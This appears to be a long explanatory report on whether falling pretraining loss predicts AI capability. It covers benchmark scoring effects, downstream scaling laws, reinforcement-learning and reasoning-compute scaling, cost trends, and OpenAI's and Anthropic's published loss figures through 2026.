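Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and their scores are surprisingly hard to predict from compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through each stage of the scoring:

1. Take the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next.
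2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the right answer's share.
4. Award a point if the right answer has the largest share.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. The percentages for the four options are probabilities from the second stage.

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Share of right answer | Points |
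|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% | 1 |
| Larger | 6% | 8% | 1% | 1% | 38% | 0 |

Compared with the smaller model, the larger model gives the right answer three times the probability, so its loss on that answer is lower. But it also gives one wrong answer eight times the probability, so it gets the question wrong. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong answers change, which the loss on the right answer doesn't measure.

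The team measured the effect with five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the result within each family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, compute and the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting the log-probabilities to ordinary probabilities did not change the correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. After the third stage, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75, and awarding points reduced that share further.

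The correlation weakens mostly before all-or-nothing scoring is applied. The Brier score, a smooth measure that the 2023 paper used to make jumps disappear, did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. Smooth scoring can therefore remove a jump without making the result on a given question predictable.

### Predicting benchmark scores from compute

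Averages over many questions are steadier than single ones, and a team at Apple has had some success in predicting them directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss altogether and use

−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescales accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. With a guessing rate of 25%, for example, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%.

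The formula is a power law, but it produces an S-curve in accuracy. Each time compute grows by a factor of 2^(1/α), −log Q halves, so Q rises to its square root. Starting from 1%, accuracy goes to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and 93%. The gains in percentage points first grow and then shrink, although the law stays the same. Tasks with many steps follow the same curve if the error per step falls as a power of compute, but the Apple team has not established why the formula works.

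The study included 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. The team fitted the formula to runs that used 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then used it to predict twelve benchmark scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. As a percentage of the score, the error ranged from 0.6% on easy science questions to 13% on a set of programming problems.

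In a separate comparison, the team tested the more common two-stage method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. The method's average relative error was more than 6%, against 2% for the direct formula. It often fitted the existing data well, but errors in the predicted loss grew when the second stage converted that loss into accuracy.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) showed a straight-line relationship between the score and a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

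Even the choice of text used to measure loss could reverse a conclusion. On a test of questions about conversations, one training dataset seemed to give better results at a given loss when the team measured loss on web pages, but a different dataset seemed better when they measured it on computer code. Results also differed between studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used more answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a reading test, seemed to show no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses.

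Much of the conflict with the Apple result comes from what each team counted. Lourie and colleagues classify a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, while the Apple formula can fit many such rises. The Apple team used popular benchmarks, kept its training recipe fixed and fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. Under those conditions, prediction works well over a moderate distance. Scores that fall with scale are a more serious problem for premise 3, because a formula in which accuracy always rises with compute cannot describe them.

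Neither study shows what happens at the frontier. The largest Apple runs used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated compute for Grok 4. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind had not been tested on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Krajewski and colleagues do cite one longer extrapolation, in which OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on a set of coding problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute, though results on individual problems did not always improve steadily.

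### Small gains per step and long tasks

So far the task has stayed the same while the model improved. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, instead ask how long a task a model can complete at a fixed success rate, s. Solving pᴴ = s for the length H gives

H = ln s / ln p

A model with a 0.90 chance of success per step can complete tasks of about 7 steps half the time. At 0.99 per step, that length rises to about 69 steps, and at 0.999 to about 690. A gain from 0.50 to 0.59, which is the same nine points as from 0.90 to 0.99, only extends the length from 1 step to 1.3.

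Sinha and colleagues describe the gains in task length as exponential. But at high success rates, length is inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so it grows exponentially over time only if the error rate shrinks exponentially. For the length to double repeatedly from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, success per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Because each increase is smaller than the last, someone who saw only those percentages might conclude that progress was slowing.

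To test models on long tasks that required no knowledge or planning, the team gave them a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came up. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but the best model in the first group, which had 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than small ones, even though their first-step scores were almost the same.

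The formula assumes that the success rate per step is constant, but in the experiment models became less accurate as the task went on. When the researchers inserted false totals into a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes later, so one error made another more likely. Larger models had this problem too, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not.

The team then tested how many additions leading 2025 models could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude one in 1,900. Both would probably have got a perfect score on a test of a few hundred single steps.

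Errors on real tasks may also be concentrated in some tasks. Suppose a model never fails on half of its tasks and has 0.98 success per step on the other half. Its average success per step is 0.99, but it completes 57% of hundred-step tasks rather than the 37% in the table. Recovering from errors can matter even more. A model with 0.90 success per step that notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes fails on only 1% of steps, the same rate as a model with 0.99 success per step that never checks its work. Better checking could therefore make the tasks a model can complete about ten times longer with no change in pretraining loss.

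Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring ignores such repairs and that keeping a running total is much simpler than real work.

### What a fall in loss can tell you

Suppose a developer announces that its new model has a loss of 1.85, down from 1.90 on the same test text. The typical probability that the model assigns to the right token has then risen by about 5% (a factor of e^0.05). Any further conclusion depends on what else changed between the two models.

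If both models learned from the same data, the one with lower loss will probably do better on tasks too. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of the same text, and models with equal loss scored about the same on all twelve benchmarks, whatever their size. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the pretraining data largely determines how loss on one text relates to loss on another text or a task. Model size, training settings and even the type of network usually had little effect on this relationship. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on this to compare network designs by their loss alone.

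A developer in this position can reasonably expect better average scores on tasks where scores have risen as loss fell. If it has measured those tasks on a series of smaller models, it may be able to predict the new scores to within a few points. But it can't rule out a decline on a particular task. And when a model scores at chance level on a task, the developer can't tell from that score how much further the loss must fall before the score improves.

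When the data differ, comparing models by loss is much less informative, and models with equal loss can have unequal abilities. Training after pretraining can also change task scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that teaching a model to follow instructions can shift these scores substantially without extra pretraining compute.

Premise 3 is therefore reasonable if it claims only that lower loss usually means a more capable model, at least when the data stay the same. But the function K(L) in the original argument depends on the task, dataset and scoring rule. A fall of 0.05 in loss may add one point to an easy exam score, leave another test score at chance, or let the model finish much longer tasks.

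## How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale

A company can also make a model better at tasks without lowering its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on AIME, a contest for the best American high-school mathematicians, and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the improvement to compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining and for long reasoning before each answer.

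The pretraining scaling laws relate compute to the error in predicting a fixed body of text, so they don't cover reinforcement learning (RL) or longer reasoning. During RL, the model writes its own training text and a checker scores it, which gives a success rate that can't exceed 100%. Longer reasoning doesn't change the model's parameters, so its pretraining loss is the same whether it thinks for an hour or answers at once.

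### What each does to a model

In a typical reinforcement learning (RL) setup, the model writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time.

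This has led many researchers to think that RL mostly amplifies what pretraining put there. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the main evidence, which is that the original model often catches up with the RL-trained one if both get many attempts at each problem. With success rate p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 1%. RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%. With 1,024 attempts, though, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, and the RL-trained one solves only the first.

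*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) most often found this pattern, especially in mathematics, but also found exceptions. On the BoxNet puzzle, which the original model rarely solved, RL on mathematics problems raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. The paper also compared the methods one model used on 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts is a small sample, so some of those methods may have been rare in the original model rather than new.

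In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found both effects in chess. They trained small transformers on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL made the model more likely to play correct moves it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led the model to play correct moves it had almost never played before, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

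According to OpenAI, o1 learned to break hard steps into easier ones, notice its mistakes and switch approach when stuck, all of which add tokens to its reasoning. A model can also use compute to attempt the same problem many times. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

### OpenAI's o1 chart

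In September 2024, OpenAI published two plots of o1's AIME accuracy against the logarithm of compute, one for compute used in reinforcement learning and one for compute used in answering. The points lie close to a straight line in both.

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that each axis covers about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, he reads accuracy as rising from about 20% to 80% with more answering compute, but only from 33% to 66% with more RL compute. He therefore takes the RL line to be half as steep. The table shows what the two slopes imply, with each kind of compute set to 1 at 20% accuracy.

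| Accuracy | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering compute | 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 | 22 | 46 | 100 |
| RL compute | 1 | 4.6 | 22 | 100 | 460 | 2,200 | 10,000 |

Each ten-point gain in accuracy requires about 2.2 times as much answering compute. If reaching 20% takes one unit, going from 20% to 30% takes 1.2 more units, and going from 70% to 80% takes 54 more. The line has to flatten soon after the chart ends, because extending it over another tenfold increase in answering compute would give an accuracy of 110%.

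The estimate in the RL row is rough. The rise from 33% to 66% gives a slope slightly more than half the other one, and at that rate, gaining the full 60 points would take about 4,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart for o3, the next model, gives a result closer to Ord's figure. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold, which implies about 7,000 times the compute for 60 points.

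Other companies have since reported similar trends. Ord found nearly the same returns to longer reasoning for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, although the score levels off below 80% for some combinations of model and test. For RL, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that success on the training problems grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, whether the model had one attempt at each problem or 16. Accuracy on unseen tasks also rose smoothly.

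### RL curves with a ceiling

A straight line can only be part of the full curve, since a success rate has a maximum. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit RL runs with an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate on problems held out from training, and C is the compute spent on RL. R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

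The next table uses invented values (R₀ = 30%, A = 60%, B = 2) and compares the S-curve with a straight line that has the same slope at the midpoint.

| RL compute (C_mid = 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 32% | 36% | 45% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| Straight line | 24% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 66% | 76% |

Between half and twice the midpoint, the two differ by about one percentage point. A company whose data ended there couldn't tell whether another fourfold increase would add twenty points or five.

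Khatri and colleagues tested the formula on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). When they fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 hours, it predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. They also fitted a power law with a ceiling, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant, to the same data. It predicted a ceiling of 100%, which dropped to 74% when they left out more of the early training.

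When compute is far above C_mid, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B), just as reducible loss shrinks as a power of compute in pretraining. But the exponent is much larger in RL. The best recipe had a B of about 2, so doubling the compute removes three quarters of the remaining distance. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. An RL run therefore gets close to its limit quickly, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

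That limit applies to one model and one training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer solutions slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth as much RL compute. A developer can keep improving performance by changing the model or recipe each time gains level off, just as pretraining successively larger models can bring loss below the level where a single model's loss stops falling.

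Not every study finds a ceiling. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and fitted a plain power law:

log F = −k(N)·log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

F is the share of problems the model gets wrong, N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level, and K_max and N₀ are constants. Larger models learn more from the same increase in compute, but k approaches a maximum, and the gain from size shrinks beyond 32 billion parameters. The formula fitted the results very closely, and the same form also fitted Llama 3 models. However, the formula has no ceiling on performance, so it implies that enough RL would remove every error, much as the 2020 pretraining law predicts zero loss.

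Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to two RL runs. Both matched the data very well, which suggests why such different formulas can all look right. When they continued the runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. Tan and colleagues found little or no improvement outside mathematics, and their larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

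Returns to RL also depend on pretraining. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed number of points to a model's puzzle score, and models pretrained on more text gained more points. A model's pretraining loss predicted its score after a given amount of RL. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. They found the same link between pretraining and RL in a mathematics model with a billion parameters, though both models are tiny by frontier standards.

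### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Ord argues that RL is a very inefficient way to use compute. He reads the o1 chart as showing that a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute gives the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in the compute used for answering. The comparison between o1 and o3 is consistent with this. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3, and o1 can match it by writing roughly three times as many tokens.

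Ord then estimates how much compute it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which required about a hundred times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that the compute used for answering would have to grow about a thousandfold for the same gain, and RL would need twice as many orders of magnitude, or a millionfold increase. Ord calls this an educated guess. One likely reason RL is so inefficient is that a model that has written thousands of tokens may learn only whether its final answer was right, while pretraining provides a correction for every token. By his estimate, RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

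Ord also thinks that RL helped mainly by teaching models to use long reasoning. The first reasoning models improved more by writing about 30 times as many tokens than by giving better answers at the same length. Unlike training, which is a one-time cost, those extra tokens add to the company's costs on every request.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts Ord's figure of 10,000. The chart behind it has few points and no numbers on its compute axes, and a better training method changes the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the best recipe climbed more than twice as steeply as an older method. On a logarithmic axis, doubling the slope would reduce 10,000 to 100. The comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't establish a new figure for frontier models, but it shows that Ord's is very uncertain.

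RL can also produce abilities that extra reasoning can't replace. Epoch AI points out that earlier models couldn't do some long tasks, however much compute they used to answer. RL doesn't always make answers longer. Meta penalised long reasoning while training Muse Spark. On AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its solutions again.

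### Was the boost temporary?

Even if RL is inefficient, scaling it up added little to total compute at first because it started from a tiny share of the total. The table sets pretraining compute to 1 and multiplies RL compute by ten in each row.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
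| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first two tenfold increases in RL compute together only double the cost of training. The third multiplies it by 5.5, and each one after that by almost ten. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. By July 2025, the two amounts were about equal for Grok 4, according to a chart xAI showed at its launch. Ord concluded in October 2025 that companies might manage one more cheap tenfold increase, after which progress from RL would become too expensive.

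By the same arithmetic, gains from RL should slow but not stop. If Ord is right that RL compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3 and tenfold again to GPT-5, it rose a hundredfold in about eleven months. Once RL is a large part of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute, which grows fivefold a year on the long-run trend. If each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain, RL would then improve capability about a third as fast as before.

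The time horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If the rapid growth of RL compute caused the speedup, growth should have returned to about threefold a year in 2026 or 2027.

Progress has not slowed so far. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index "continues unabated". METR estimated that same month that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the period when RL was supposedly giving its one-time boost. METR's time horizon is a weaker check, because its tasks were already too easy for the best models by spring.

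The prediction for 2026 was wrong, but its premise about RL may still be right. The prediction also assumed that nothing else would speed up, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing more of the research. Companies reveal too little about their RL spending for outsiders to separate RL's contribution from these other causes.

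### Capability at any price and at a fixed price

A model has no single score if the score depends on how much a company spends on each answer. METR (2026) distinguishes two measures. The first is the score at a high level of spending, ideally where more spending no longer helps. This measures what AI can do at any price, but it has no definite value if the score never levels off. The second is the lowest spending that reaches a fixed score. This measures the cost of a known capability, and it has no finite value until some model has that capability.

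*The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that much of the progress on difficult tests required more expensive models, so record scores can give a distorted picture of how much performance a dollar buys. But the same study found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Better chips, better algorithms and competition all contributed.

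On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the cost of reaching a given score fell because a newer model needed fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. The latest estimate is higher. Stewart reports that two Epoch AI researchers, David Roodman and Luke Emberson, found a fall of 47% a quarter over the past three years, or about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost about $3,800 a year later and $300 after two years.

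Falling prices also raise the score that a fixed budget can buy. On the straight part of the o1 chart, using ten times as much compute to answer adds 30 points. If prices fell thirteenfold a year at every level of accuracy, a customer who spent the same amount each year would gain about 33 points a year until the line bent. METR notes that new models would shift the whole cost curve this way only if the relative costs of different scores stayed the same, and they may not. Small models trained on the outputs of large ones do especially well on standard tests but, according to Epoch AI, tend to be more brittle elsewhere. The price of dependable work may therefore be falling more slowly than the price of a given test score.

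It would take 16 months for a thirteenfold yearly fall in prices to offset the thirtyfold increase in tokens that worried Ord, and about two years for a fivefold yearly fall. That helps customers who are content with last year's abilities, but those who always need the newest model have to pay the launch price each time.

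## Loss and capability at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2022

Until late 2026, the leading AI companies kept their pretraining losses secret, so outsiders had to study how loss relates to ability in small or old models. On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022. On 4 December, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Both were writing about how companies might agree to limit the pace of AI development, but their figures also allow a direct check of premise 3 on frontier models.

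### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports the losses from Pachocki's post, and the table lists them with the corresponding probabilities.

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
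| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | An unnamed model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | None yet (Pachocki's extrapolation) |

All of these losses are far below 1.8, the floor that the corrected Chinchilla law gives for web text. They can be this low because code is more repetitive than ordinary writing and has a lower floor. Pachocki doesn't know what the floor is for OpenAI's code.

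He expects further new abilities at a loss of about 0.7 but can't say which ones. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI found out only afterwards that a loss of 0.76 was low enough for new mathematics.

Most of the early improvement came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that the loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had a lower loss of about 0.88, but the models after it returned to roughly GPT-4's level. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026, though GPT-5.5 only matched the loss GPT-4.5 had reached a year earlier. GPT-6.2 had a much lower loss, and an unreleased model had a lower one still.

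### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, but its figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because each company tests on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable.

Even the slopes of two companies' loss curves can differ when their models are identical, because each company tests on its own code. Suppose one company's loss falls from 0.90 to 0.80 between two models. A second company has the same two models, but half of its test code is standard text that both predict perfectly. If the other half is like the first company's code, the second company's loss falls from 0.45 to 0.40, so its slope is half as steep. It is safer to compare the ratio of each curve's slopes before and after a bend, since the standard text would halve both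 slopes.

Loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 at both companies, but the change is clearer at OpenAI, perhaps partly because its loss had been nearly flat before then, while Anthropic's had kept falling. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's reading of both curves.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

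Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on AECI, a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The figures in the table come from oaoage's summary.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. The best ECI score has been rising by 16.6 points a year, so if the two indexes have similar scales, the gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning.

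GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of these models, but it scores lower than both o1 and o3. Loss still seems to matter when the later training is similar. OpenAI trained neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 to reason at length. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scores ten points higher.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but rising scores, of 130, 133 and 140. The larger gain came with 3.7, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

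The loss can also make a model look much worse than it is. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (30 November 2026), imagines a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes its average loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. Kaplan warns of a milder version, in which a company's choices about training or the format of the test change the loss without a matching change in ability.

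OpenAI's scores also kept rising through the rest of the flat period. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scored 147 in April 2025, GPT-5 scored 150 in August and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain, at METR, fitted OpenAI's losses, excluding its unreleased model, with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second. Going from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the first rate and eleven months at the second.

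The ratio of the two slopes is about seven, but Techkoll reports that it ranges from four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend. The ratio is sensitive to the fit because the early slope is small. If the later slope stayed at 0.156, an early slope of 0.039 would give a ratio of four, and an early slope of 0.016 would give about ten. The early line also averages the large drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with almost three flat years. The evidence for a break is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a ratio of seven.

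Capability growth did not speed up at the same time. Both the ECI and METR's own capability index stayed on their earlier trends in early 2026. This is surprising if a lower loss makes models more capable. GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o with a loss only 0.028 lower. If every 0.028 reduction in loss added ten points, the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would add 50 points, or about three years of progress on the index at the usual rate. Two models are too few to establish a rate, but even half that gain should have been visible.

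On 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason before answering. The ECI lets models use many tokens, so getting better at this can raise scores while the pretraining loss stays the same. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more of it may have come from pretraining in 2026. Overall capability could then rise steadily even though the sources of progress changed.

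METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its research reports. The explanation depends on some coincidence in timing, because one source of progress has to slow as the other speeds up. But that slowdown is plausible if Ord was right that gains from reinforcement learning would shrink.

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separated this trend by company in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) and found that the speedup was OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. OpenAI's capability therefore accelerated while its loss was flat, and when its loss began to fall faster, its capability kept growing at the same pace as before.

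### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had trouble training larger models and then solved the problem. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before a model internally named Spud arrived around March 2026. Meanwhile, the company had acquired far more chips than its pretraining runs were using, so once it solved the problem, it could train several larger models in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, and gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which would be enough time for such a run.

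Research may have piled up in the same way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If a company finds improvements steadily but uses them all in one new model, its loss stays flat for two years and then drops. gw thinks ordinary human research and unused chips explain the break well enough to be the default explanation, and criticises METR for leaving it out. This explanation fits the sudden change and explains why Anthropic, whose loss never stopped falling, shows a weaker break. But GPT-4.5 complicates the explanation for OpenAI, because it was a larger model and did reach a lower loss.

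AI systems may also have contributed to the research. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's capabilities to AI doing more of the work, but the case is weaker for the fall in OpenAI's loss. A model released in February or March 2026 depends on methods that researchers developed in 2025, when AI agents were less useful, so AI help is more plausible for GPT-6.2 than for the start of the break. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and Lorica adds that AI itself would contribute to them. Advances forecast for 2027 can't explain a fall that began a year earlier.

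nostalgebraist doubts the AI explanation even for Anthropic's capabilities. OpenAI's scores sped up about twofold in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the cause, and most people credited reinforcement learning. Anthropic's later speedup is about the same size, so it may be the same change arriving a year late. If AI help had come on top of reinforcement learning, one might expect two speedups at one company, and the public scores show only one at each. Those scores are sparse and noisy, though, and a single bend in late 2025 is consistent with either cause.

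Other explanations concern the measurement. OpenAI tests its models on code, and Ord has objected that newer models learn from more code than older ones. A model could then get much better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. Raschka also says developers still have to work out what share of the training text should be code.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods had cut it by a factor of 3.7. They measured results on ten fairly easy benchmarks because they considered loss on a fixed text meaningless when the training data differ. OpenAI's chart shows loss on a fixed text for models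 whose training data differ, so some of the fall in loss could come from training data that look more like the test.

In Ivanov's study, the losses of publicly available models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection rose and fell together, which gives some reason to discount this objection. None of those models came from OpenAI, so the result doesn't rule out a change in OpenAI's own data. But it does mean that loss on code can be a fair guide to loss on other text, even across models with different training data.

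A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the curve. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens. If the losses on a file's tokens add up to 900, the average is 0.90 with 1,000 tokens but 0.95 with 950, although the model predicts the file equally well. An uncorrected switch would therefore make GPT-4o look worse than it is, and some of the flat period and its contrast with 2026 would come from the switch. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused the fall itself.

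OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out code to test on. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks possible but unlikely. Chance alone would be a poor explanation, because every model predicted the same text, so unusually difficult code would raise all the losses together. A more realistic danger is that the small sample covers only a few kinds of code, and newer models happen to have improved most at those.

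### Plotting loss against compute

OpenAI's chart plots losses by date, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the compute plot.

| Explanation | Position of the 2026 models | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI resumed scaling | On the same curve as earlier models, but farther right | None |
| People or AI found better methods | Below the earlier curve | A record of who found what, and when |
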